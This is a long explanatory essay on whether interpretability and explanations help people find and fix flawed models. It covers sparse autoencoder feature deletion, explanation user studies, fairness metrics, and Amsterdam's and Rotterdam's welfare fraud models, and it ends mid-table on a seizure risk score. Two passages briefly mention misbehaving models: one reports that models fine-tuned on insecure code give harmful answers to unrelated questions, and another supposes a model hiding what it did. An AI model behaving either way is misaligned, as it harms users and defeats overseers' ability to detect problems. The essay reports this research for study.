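
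The classifier used the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to identify 67 features that contributed to its answers. They read passages that strongly activated each feature and judged 55 features irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They set these 55 to zero and, in one version, trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

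| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features deleted, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender instead of their profession. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. Retraining on biased data did no harm because the gender features were gone and the classifier had to rely mostly on the remaining features.

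The last row uses no interpretability. A developer who has labelled biographies of male nurses and female professors can train on them and get a result at least as good. Reading the features replaced those labels, so it is useful when nobody can collect them.

Deleting individual neurons worked much less well than deleting sparse autoencoder features. Almost none of the neurons had a recognisable meaning, so the researchers could not judge which to delete. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender signal, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) later got accuracy comparable to that from deleting features on the same task, by training a sparse linear classifier on the features and ranking them by their influence.

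Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove unwanted concepts during training instead of afterwards. Their method blocks chosen directions in a language model's internal activity while the model learns a new task, so it has to find a solution that doesn't use them. They applied this to models that start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after learning to write insecure code. Blocking the relevant directions cut these harmful answers tenfold without reducing performance on the data the models were trained on.

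The method does not always work. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), an earlier version, reports success in 10 of 16 scenarios on a task that required a model to answer the intended multiple-choice question and ignore another. The usual alternative is to add training data that show the intended behaviour. The biography results suggest that, where such data exist, it is hard to do better than training on them.

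All these methods need someone to recognise which features are unwanted. *Sparse Feature Circuits* presents its method as usable even by people who don't know the shortcut in advance, since they only have to judge whether each feature is relevant to the task. That is easy enough when the task is to tell nurses from professors. But a doctor reviewing a pneumonia model would rightly call asthma relevant and keep it. The model's error was to treat asthma as lowering a patient's risk, and a list of features doesn't show the direction of an effect.

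### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data of image models and tested whether post-hoc explanations would reveal them. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some feature attributions also pointed to shortcuts that the model wasn't using.

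Sparse autoencoders looked like an improvement because they produce a list of features without anyone having to say what to search for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested their practical value using *probes*, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect something, such as whether a headline comes from a newspaper's front page. The paper compared probes that used sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets.

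One study imitated a practitioner by picking the best method for each dataset using validation data and measuring its AUC on separate test data. Adding autoencoder probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average AUC, and did not help when training examples were few or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, an autoencoder probe did no better than plain logistic regression.

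This last result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that sparse features helped a great deal when image labels were wrong. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also compared sparse features with different baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues tuned their ordinary probes to avoid overfitting, which may give the same protection against wrong labels as sparse features do.

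Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight datasets in which the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. The ordinary probes again generalised better on the whole, possibly because the autoencoder probes relied on accidental features. A probe for the phrase "living room", for example, had included a feature for objects related to scientific experiments. The researchers had one AI model describe the features and another rank them by relevance, and then dropped the less relevant ones. This raised AUC on the shifted test data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of three tasks, while the third seemed to need all eight of its features.

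That seems to be a small example of inspection leading to repair. But when Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to find spurious correlations and faulty datasets, they could get similar results with simple methods that didn't use autoencoders. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding shortcuts, but an example of a shortcut found with one is weak evidence for funding them unless somebody has also tried simpler methods.

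In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help people, or AI agents working for them, understand why a model did something. They built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model's answers, then edits the prompt and reruns the model to measure whether each edit changes the behaviour. In one case, misleading parameter names caused a model to make a coding error.

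Karvonen and colleagues then gave other AI agents the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, including a sparse autoencoder. Agents with a tool predicted no better than agents with only the transcript. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never indicated that one caused the other, and they sometimes misled the agent.

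The behaviours in this test were mostly simple, and anyone with access to the model could have checked the answer by running the edit. Interpretability might help more with complicated behaviour, such as a model hiding what it did, where a clean experiment is hard to design. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable, but treat their evidence about causes as only suggestive until experiments confirm it.

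So far, testing how language models behave has been better at finding their faults than reading their internals. Swapping names revealed the bias in hiring, and the internal edit came afterwards. Amsterdam's experience with its welfare model suggests that readable models need such tests too. But an experimenter has to think of the right change to make. Nobody would have tested whether a model treated asthma as protecting pneumonia patients without some reason to suspect it, and in the 1990s that reason came from reading a rule the model had learned.

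### Predicting failures from the inside

If developers could predict from a model's internals how it will behave on unfamiliar data, they might not have to think of every test. Lee and colleagues think such predictions are what let people act on an interpretation. They give the example of a translation model with a gender bias, which might respond to gender directly or use the person's profession as a proxy. Researchers could reproduce evidence for either explanation. They can tell which one should guide the repair only by testing the different predictions the two make about new sentences.

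Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied 270 small networks trained to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires correct nesting. Both accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the first accepts "())(". The training data contained no strings on which the two rules disagree.

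All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar ones, some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few single-layer networks accepted any unfamiliar string that started with an opening bracket. Ordinary testing could not have revealed this shortcut, because the networks did not use it on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues examined the networks' *attention heads*, components that set how much each symbol contributes to a later calculation. In some networks, a head distinguished positions where the string so far had more closing brackets than opening ones from positions where it didn't. Networks that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. The researchers could therefore predict which rule a network would follow without showing it any unfamiliar strings.

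They then disabled the pattern by making every head pay equal attention to all earlier symbols. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average. On unfamiliar strings, networks with one type of head became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected. Networks with the more common type became better at it, because that type of head had interfered with the rule even though it was also a sign of it.

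Repairing a model by deleting features is risky because a feature that accompanies a shortcut may be suppressing the shortcut. Deleting it could make the model perform worse on new data while hardly changing its scores on familiar data. *Sparse Feature Circuits* avoided this risk by testing its edited classifier on balanced data, but a developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is does not have such data.

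The prediction method is also far from practical use. Li and colleagues knew both rules in advance and could learn which pattern goes with which rule from hundreds of networks, whereas a bank has one model and no list of the rules it might have learned. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested language models on tasks such as retrieving facts and following instructions. They found that the internal features with a distinctive causal role in producing an answer were the best predictors of whether the answer to an unfamiliar input would be correct. The two findings are compatible, because a pattern can help predict behaviour without causing it, even if the causes usually predict it better.

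*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to test such predictions on much stronger models. Entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as new variable names, irrelevant information or typing errors. They predict whether the model will still solve the problem after the change. For each problem, the organisers write a small program that produces many variants and calculates the right answers.

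Some changes to a problem's text sharply reduce a model's accuracy. On one problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% after rephrasing. On another, Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 60% to 30% after the organisers added typing errors. These are selected examples from models that are no longer the latest, so they don't show how fragile such models are in general.

The organisers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, in a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe of the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), and a classifier based on signs of the model's confidence during reasoning was right 69% of the time (±10 points). Internal signals therefore seem to carry some information about robustness, but the probe was barely better than chance.

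The organisers planned to present the results at a workshop on 11 or 12 December 2026. The rules allow entrants to use token probabilities and other statistics that require no understanding of a model's mechanisms, so a high score may not be due to interpretability. To show that interpretability helped, the organisers would have to compare the winning method with the best one that uses only such statistics.

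## Studies of people who are given explanations

The arguments from regulation, fairness and reliability all depend on somebody reading an explanation and acting well on it. A refused applicant has to recognise a mistake in the record, and a doctor has to notice when a model's advice doesn't fit the patient. Researchers can test this by giving people the same predictions with and without an explanation and comparing what they do. Most of these experiments use post-hoc explanations, so there is less evidence about interpretable models.

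### A readable formula for apartment prices

In four experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*) paid 3,800 people, recruited online, to estimate what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. Participants saw predictions from an interpretable linear model, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants also saw these weights. The model used either these two inputs or eight, but its predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented it.

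In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised estimating the prices of ten apartments, learning the true price each time. For each of twelve more apartments, they guessed what a model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. A comparison group estimated the prices without a model.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input version. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people adjusting its predictions, so following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

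The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom, which was far too much. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. People who had correctly guessed the model's high prediction may also have stuck too closely to that number. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse. In the fourth, 800 people were not asked to guess the model's prediction. The weights again made people worse at correcting the model, but this effect largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of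 bedrooms and bathrooms.

The researchers had found this test case by reading their own formula and seeing that extra bathrooms would produce absurd prices, which they note would have been harder with an opaque model. Seeing the weights therefore helped people looking for the model's faults but hindered people pricing one apartment after another. This suggests giving the formula to someone with time to study it, and showing staff who use the model a warning about unusual cases. However, the experiments covered only laypeople and one kind of model, so a loan officer with a short list of rules might do better.

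### What post-hoc explanations add to a prediction

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of experiments from 27 articles, most of them on post-hoc explanations. In each experiment, people classified cases for which the researchers knew the right answers. Haag divided each difference in accuracy by how much accuracy typically varied between participants, to make different tasks comparable.

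People given AI predictions and explanations did better than people without help by 0.52 on this scale, but better than people given only the predictions by just 0.09. If accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points between participants, these gains would be 5.2 and 0.9 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction.

Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with the lowest, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactuals, though the difference between types of explanation could be due to chance. The result for counterfactuals is also weak evidence about their value to a refused applicant, because these participants were judging cases, not contesting decisions about themselves.

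For images, a common explanation is a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with such maps, found that people's performance depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on factors related to the explanation.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Adding saliency maps to AI predictions did not produce a statistically significant gain in neurosurgeons' accuracy in one experiment, although specialists might be expected to gain more from explanations because they can check them against what they know. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes the experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and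 saliency maps.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were more accurate on average when they saw explanations with the AI's predictions than when they saw predictions alone. The average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. But only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

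Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) tested how well people could check whether a program had correctly aligned a flat medical image with a three-dimensional scan. Their accuracy, adjusted for how often the AI makes mistakes in practice, was 54.7% without AI, 71% with AI alone and 68.1% with AI and explanations. People trusted the AI more when it came with explanations, and they often failed to overrule it when it was wrong.

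Following wrong advice in this way is called *overreliance*. In the mammography pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists who consulted a wrong suggestion made a wrong diagnosis 72% of the time. Errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups. The radiologists often looked at heatmaps, frequently before looking at the AI's suggestion, but made little use of numerical attributions.

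Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences, which doctors may find easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only the diagnosis.

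Explanation may not account for all of this large benefit, because asking GPT-4 to reason also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 80% of cases with reasoning and 75% without. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. But that comparison leaves out many cases where help could have mattered, and results were still better with reasoning in another analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right.

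The evidence that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes is weaker. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain output. With the list, they followed the first suggestion 80% of the time. These figures come from few cases, since GPT-4 with reasoning was wrong on only four of the 20.

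Explanations do not always lead people to rely too much on a model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Across the reviewed studies, overreliance was a particular problem when explanations seemed very reassuring or when clinicians were short of time.

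### Learning when to trust a model

Participants may use explanations poorly because they never find out when the model was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies to see whether a person and an AI together did better than the more accurate of the two alone. This is a stricter test than Haag's. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, a model 85%, and the doctor with the model 82%. The model has helped the doctor, but the hospital would get better diagnoses from the model alone.

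In studies that gave people explanations but did not tell them the right answers, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 on a scale like Haag's. In studies that did both, they did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero. Without explanations, telling people the right answers made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations may help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is. But only ten of the 74 studies told people the right answers, and none varied this at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

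A typical study in the reanalysis was one session with about 30 cases, whereas a bank or hospital may use the same model for years. Staff who regularly learn the outcomes could become much better at using explanations than the participants were. However, a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. The discouraging laboratory results may therefore apply better to lending than to work where the right answer is soon known.

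Experimenters also often include more AI mistakes than staff would see at work, because they need enough of them to study. A worker who sees a mistake once in a hundred cases may be less alert than a participant who sees one in every four.

The people in all these experiments judged individual cases and could not change the model, so the results are evidence against the idea that explanations make a person a reliable check on each decision. The experiments did not test whether an engineer or a doctor who studies a whole model can repair it, as Caruana and colleagues proposed for the pneumonia model.

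### Judging whether a model is fair

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) identifies seven claims in 175 articles about what explanations do for fairness. The vaguest is that explanations help achieve fairness, with no mention of which kind or for whom. Three concern formal measures of fairness, such as equal approval rates. These claims are that explanations help people detect unfairness, find its sources and reduce it. The other three concern people's own views of fairness. These are that explanations make a model seem fairer, help people judge whether it is fair, and let decision-makers apply their own idea of fairness.

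If a model treats a group badly, a good explanation should make people think it less fair. Deck and colleagues cite a study in which this happened when explanations helped people understand biased outcomes. A company that wanted explanations to reassure its customers would consider the same result a failure.

Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correctly calculated explanation. Some articles treat a low attribution for a sensitive input as a guarantee of equal approval rates, although the model may be using a proxy such as postal district. A company can also manipulate its explanations to hide discrimination. Deck and colleagues therefore doubt that auditors who care about outcomes should rely on how people interpret explanations, since statistics can measure outcomes directly.

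Explanations may be more useful for measuring how much refused applicants would have to change, which approval rates leave out. Suppose a lender using the simple score refuses 40% of each of two groups, but refused applicants fall 3 points short in one group and 15 points short in the other. Those in the first group need one more year in the job, and those in the second need five. Counterfactuals would reveal this difference unless someone had manipulated them to hide it.

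The survey mainly examines what explanations could establish about fairness. It does not measure how often auditors or loan officers who read the explanations find real discrimination.

### Lawyers read a credit refusal

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether common post-hoc explanations would satisfy the GDPR. They contacted about thirty specialists, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each.

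The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser. The bank had used a random forest to refuse loans to two customers, one of whom the model had wrongly classed as high-risk. Every expert saw a SHAP chart describing the whole model and two of three types of explanation for the individual decisions: a SHAP chart, counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and rules from the program LORE. LORE gives one rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

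| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Enough to contest the refusal? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP, one decision | 8 | Evenly divided | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Half no, half unsure | Divided |

Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. One interviewee struggled despite having "read a paper or two" on the subject. Several wanted plain text instead of charts, so better presentation might have solved part of the problem. The experts' answers were much the same whether or not the model had been right about the customer.

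The experts preferred counterfactuals as grounds for contesting a refusal, which fits the Court of Justice's suggestion in CK's case, but a small majority of six people is weak evidence. One expert thought that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because it shows them where to ask further questions.

State and colleagues did not test an interpretable model. They point out that such models can also be too complex for customers to understand without a separate explanation. A two-input score would probably have given customers better grounds for contesting a refusal than the SHAP charts did.

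## Interpretable models in public use

Cities and hospitals apply models to real people for months or years, while participants in laboratory studies judge a few dozen cases, usually without consequences for anyone. A few cities and hospitals have let outsiders examine the results. In the best-documented case, Amsterdam built an EBM called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate.

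### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model that would flag fewer applications but find more of those with errors. It also wanted to avoid repeating the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles.

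Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed Smart Check with the city's cooperation. The model added up readable curves for 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, during the pilot an employee then checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating. Other employees carried out the investigation and made the final decision.

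The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. It excluded age partly because the Participation Council, a panel of welfare recipients and advocates, objected. The council still rejected the project in March 2022 because it considered using so much personal data disproportionate when few applications were irregular.

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that staff had some freedom in deciding which cases counted as "investigation-worthy", so the model could have learned their prejudices. The 3,400 cases were also unusual in that more than half carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

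The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff reinvestigate the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. It measured fairness by the *false positive share*, the fraction of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. By this measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than those with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers had wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

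The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality, much as Alcarva did with his credit models. This almost eliminated the gap between people with Western and non-Western nationalities. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew. The city had not checked its model for bias against parents.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model to screen nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, having spent roughly €500,000, and went back to its caseworkers, who were known to be biased in the same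 directions.

The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody knows which of the same applicants the caseworkers would have flagged.

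The numbers were also small. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of them and 10% of the men. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The pilot gave the city good reason not to trust the model, but weaker evidence that its bias had reversed.

### One model, opposite biases

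Lighthouse Reports published detailed results for the first version of Smart Check. The table converts them into numbers per 1,000 applicants in each group, with the published percentages in brackets.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 346 of 1,000 (34.58%) | 530 of 1,000 (53.04%) | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 137 of 1,000 (13.70%) | 177 of 1,000 (17.68%) | Non-Dutch |
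| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 137 of 346 (39.60%) | 177 of 530 (33.33%) | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, among the blameless | 137 of 530 (25.86%) | 177 of 403 (43.88%) | Non-Dutch |

The model's flags were more likely to be mistaken when the applicant was Dutch. But among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model was 70% more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. Someone could cite the first fact to defend the model or the second to attack it.

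The same dispute arose over COMPAS, a score used in the United States to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that sold it, answered that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

These measures conflict because the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people who really belong in the flagged category. The published figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were investigation-worthy. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *m* the share of investigation-worthy cases that the model misses, and *w* the share of its flags that are wrong. The model then correctly flags *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For each correct flag, it makes *w*/(1 − *w*) wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags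 by the blameless share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives

wrongly flagged among the blameless = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *w*/(1 − *w*) × (1 − *m*).

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova used this relationship to show that if two groups have different base rates, a score whose flags are equally reliable in both must have unequal error rates. If Smart Check had missed half of the cases that warranted investigation in each group, and a third of its flags had been wrong in each, it would still have flagged 22% of blameless Dutch applicants and 37% of blameless non-Dutch ones.

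*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction, though in the formula above it is enough that no flag is wrong. Otherwise, a developer has to choose which measures to equalize. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that a model can miss the same share of cases in both groups and make equally reliable flags only if it wrongly flags a larger share of the people who aren't cases in one group than in the other. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a model can combine equal flagging rates with equal error rates only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are useless.

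The theorem only rules out making all the measures equal. A more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once, since a perfect one would wrongly flag nobody. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorem when it says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. This does happen often, and the gap in the share of wrong flags grew after the reweighting.

The choice between fairness measures depends on how mistakes affect people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a test that only triggers a second look, while equal false positive rates may matter most for a decision to detain someone. Smart Check only triggered a second look, but that could mean a home visit, so the city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly.

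Its measure also made the gap look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be both blameless and flagged, but among blameless applicants alone, they were 70% more likely to be flagged. The first figure is lower because the data counted a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants as blameless.

Making false positive rates equal across groups also has drawbacks, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using this equality as a measure of fairness. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. To equalize the false positive rates, the developer lowers the threshold for the second group, so the model flags some of its members at a risk that would not get someone in the first group flagged. The developer also has to use group membership to set the thresholds.

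### What people could learn from the model

Amsterdam's choice of an EBM helped outsiders understand how the model would treat an individual. Journalists used the versions the city disclosed to build a hypothetical applicant and see how the model calculated the applicant's score. The Participation Council's objections also led to changes before the pilot, but the council mainly objected to inputs, which a city can also publish for an opaque model.

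The findings about bias came from comparing outcomes between groups. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so journalists sent officials their tests. The officials ran them on the real data and returned totals by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. This arrangement would have worked just as well with a neural network, because it depended on outcomes, information about applicants' backgrounds and the city's cooperation.

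Reading the curves would not have replaced these tests, because curves alone do not reveal proxies. They also cannot show whether investigators labelled the past cases fairly. The model seemed to flag 354 non-Dutch applicants correctly. If investigators had wrongly labelled about 33 of them as worth investigating, and had made no such mistakes about Dutch applicants, the share of wrong flags would have been equal for the two groups, and the model's apparent bias against Dutch applicants on that measure would have disappeared.

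The simpler and more probable cause of the excess investigations is that cases deserving investigation were more common in the training data than among real applications. Suppose the shares were 50% and 7%, and nothing else differed. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Among real applicants, the odds are 0.07/0.93 = 0.075 times as high, which makes the probability about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of deserving investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

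Anyone who knew both shares could have made this correction, and it works for any model that outputs probabilities. Lighthouse Reports also thinks a higher threshold would easily have reduced the number of flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Even good tests can miss discrimination against people with a particular combination of characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results by migration background would not rule out discrimination against migrant women. The published tests covered one characteristic at a time.

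### Rotterdam's more opaque model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model with 500 decision trees and 315 inputs to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. It selected an average of about 1,000 people a year for investigation. The inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and some of the training data, which the city had accidentally left in a web page. Since nobody could follow the model's 500 decision trees, the journalists ran experiments. For example, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, kept all other inputs the same and compared the scores. The women were 1.25 times as likely as the men to receive a high-risk score. People with poor Dutch language skills were 2.2 times as likely to receive one as people with good skills.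 A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be high-risk as a profile of a single Dutch man.

Comparing average scores in the original data would have understated the effect of gender. Women's average score was about 0.01 higher than men's there, but almost 0.02 higher when the experiments changed only gender, because other characteristics partly offset the effect in the original data. An EBM's term for gender could have shown this effect directly. The experiments took more work and sometimes created unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child, but they revealed much of the same information about an opaque model.

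An EBM's graph for age, plotted alongside the data, might also have revealed that young people were underrepresented in the training data. Age was the model's most important input, but only 52 people in the data were under 27. A representative sample would have included about 880.

The journalists did not have the results of the investigations, so they couldn't calculate any of the error rates available for Amsterdam. They could show that the model gave women higher scores, but not whether it wrongly flagged them more often. Rotterdam's code included a test for whether the model selected some groups too often, but the city confirmed that staff had not used it. The city said it suspended the model after similar internal checks found bias that it could not remove.

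Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, asked whether better explanations would have made Rotterdam's system safer. They identified five hazards and concluded that even ideal explanations could reasonably mitigate only two: staff misinterpreting the model's output and recipients struggling to complain about it. Explanations would not have fixed poor data, made the city tell people that a model had selected them, or stopped it from investigating the same people repeatedly after finding nothing wrong.

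An interpretable model would not have eliminated these hazards either. Buszydlik and colleagues argue that even a logistic regression would have been impossible to follow with 315 inputs. One program's counterfactuals required people to change as many as 70 inputs. The researchers based their conclusions on documents about the system and did not test the alternatives.

An independent committee convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit was more favourable to simple models. In El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, the committee judged boosted trees too complex to explain to citizens and recommended simpler methods, such as logistic regression. It warned that simple profiles drawn up by hand can also discriminate, and advised cities to keep investigating a random sample of welfare recipients.

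A random sample gives a city outcomes for people whom neither a model nor a caseworker singled out. In Rotterdam, about half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, but investigators found violations in only 21% of a random sample. Without such a sample, a city cannot easily tell whether a group breaks rules more often or has been investigated more often. Investigators' judgments can still be biased even when the cases are chosen at random.

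Neither city's experience can show what difference interpretability made, because neither had a control group. Comparing the two cities doesn't isolate its effect either, since their models also differed in inputs, data and purpose. For a fair test, Amsterdam could have trained an opaque model on the same past cases and randomly assigned new applications to the EBM, the opaque model or a caseworker. Investigators who didn't know which of the three had screened each application would have checked the flagged applications and a random sample of the rest.

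### A seizure score in hospitals

Interpretable models have done better in some hospitals. Critically ill patients can have seizures without visible signs, so doctors monitor their brains with electroencephalography (EEG), which is expensive to run continuously. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used 5,427 recordings to build a short score called 2HELPS2B. It gives one point for an earlier seizure, one for each of four patterns in the EEG, and two for a fifth pattern, brief bursts of rhythmic activity. The published risks follow the formula

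risk = 1/(1 + *e*^(3 − points)),

so a patient with no points has a risk of about 5%, and one with three points has a risk of 50%. A doctor can add up the points by hand.

The score had an AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.837 for a logistic regression that used 21 inputs and unrounded weights. That is a small loss for a much simpler model, but Struck and colleagues did not compare it with boosted trees or a neural network.

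In Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, researchers tested it on 2,111 new patients at six medical centres:

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
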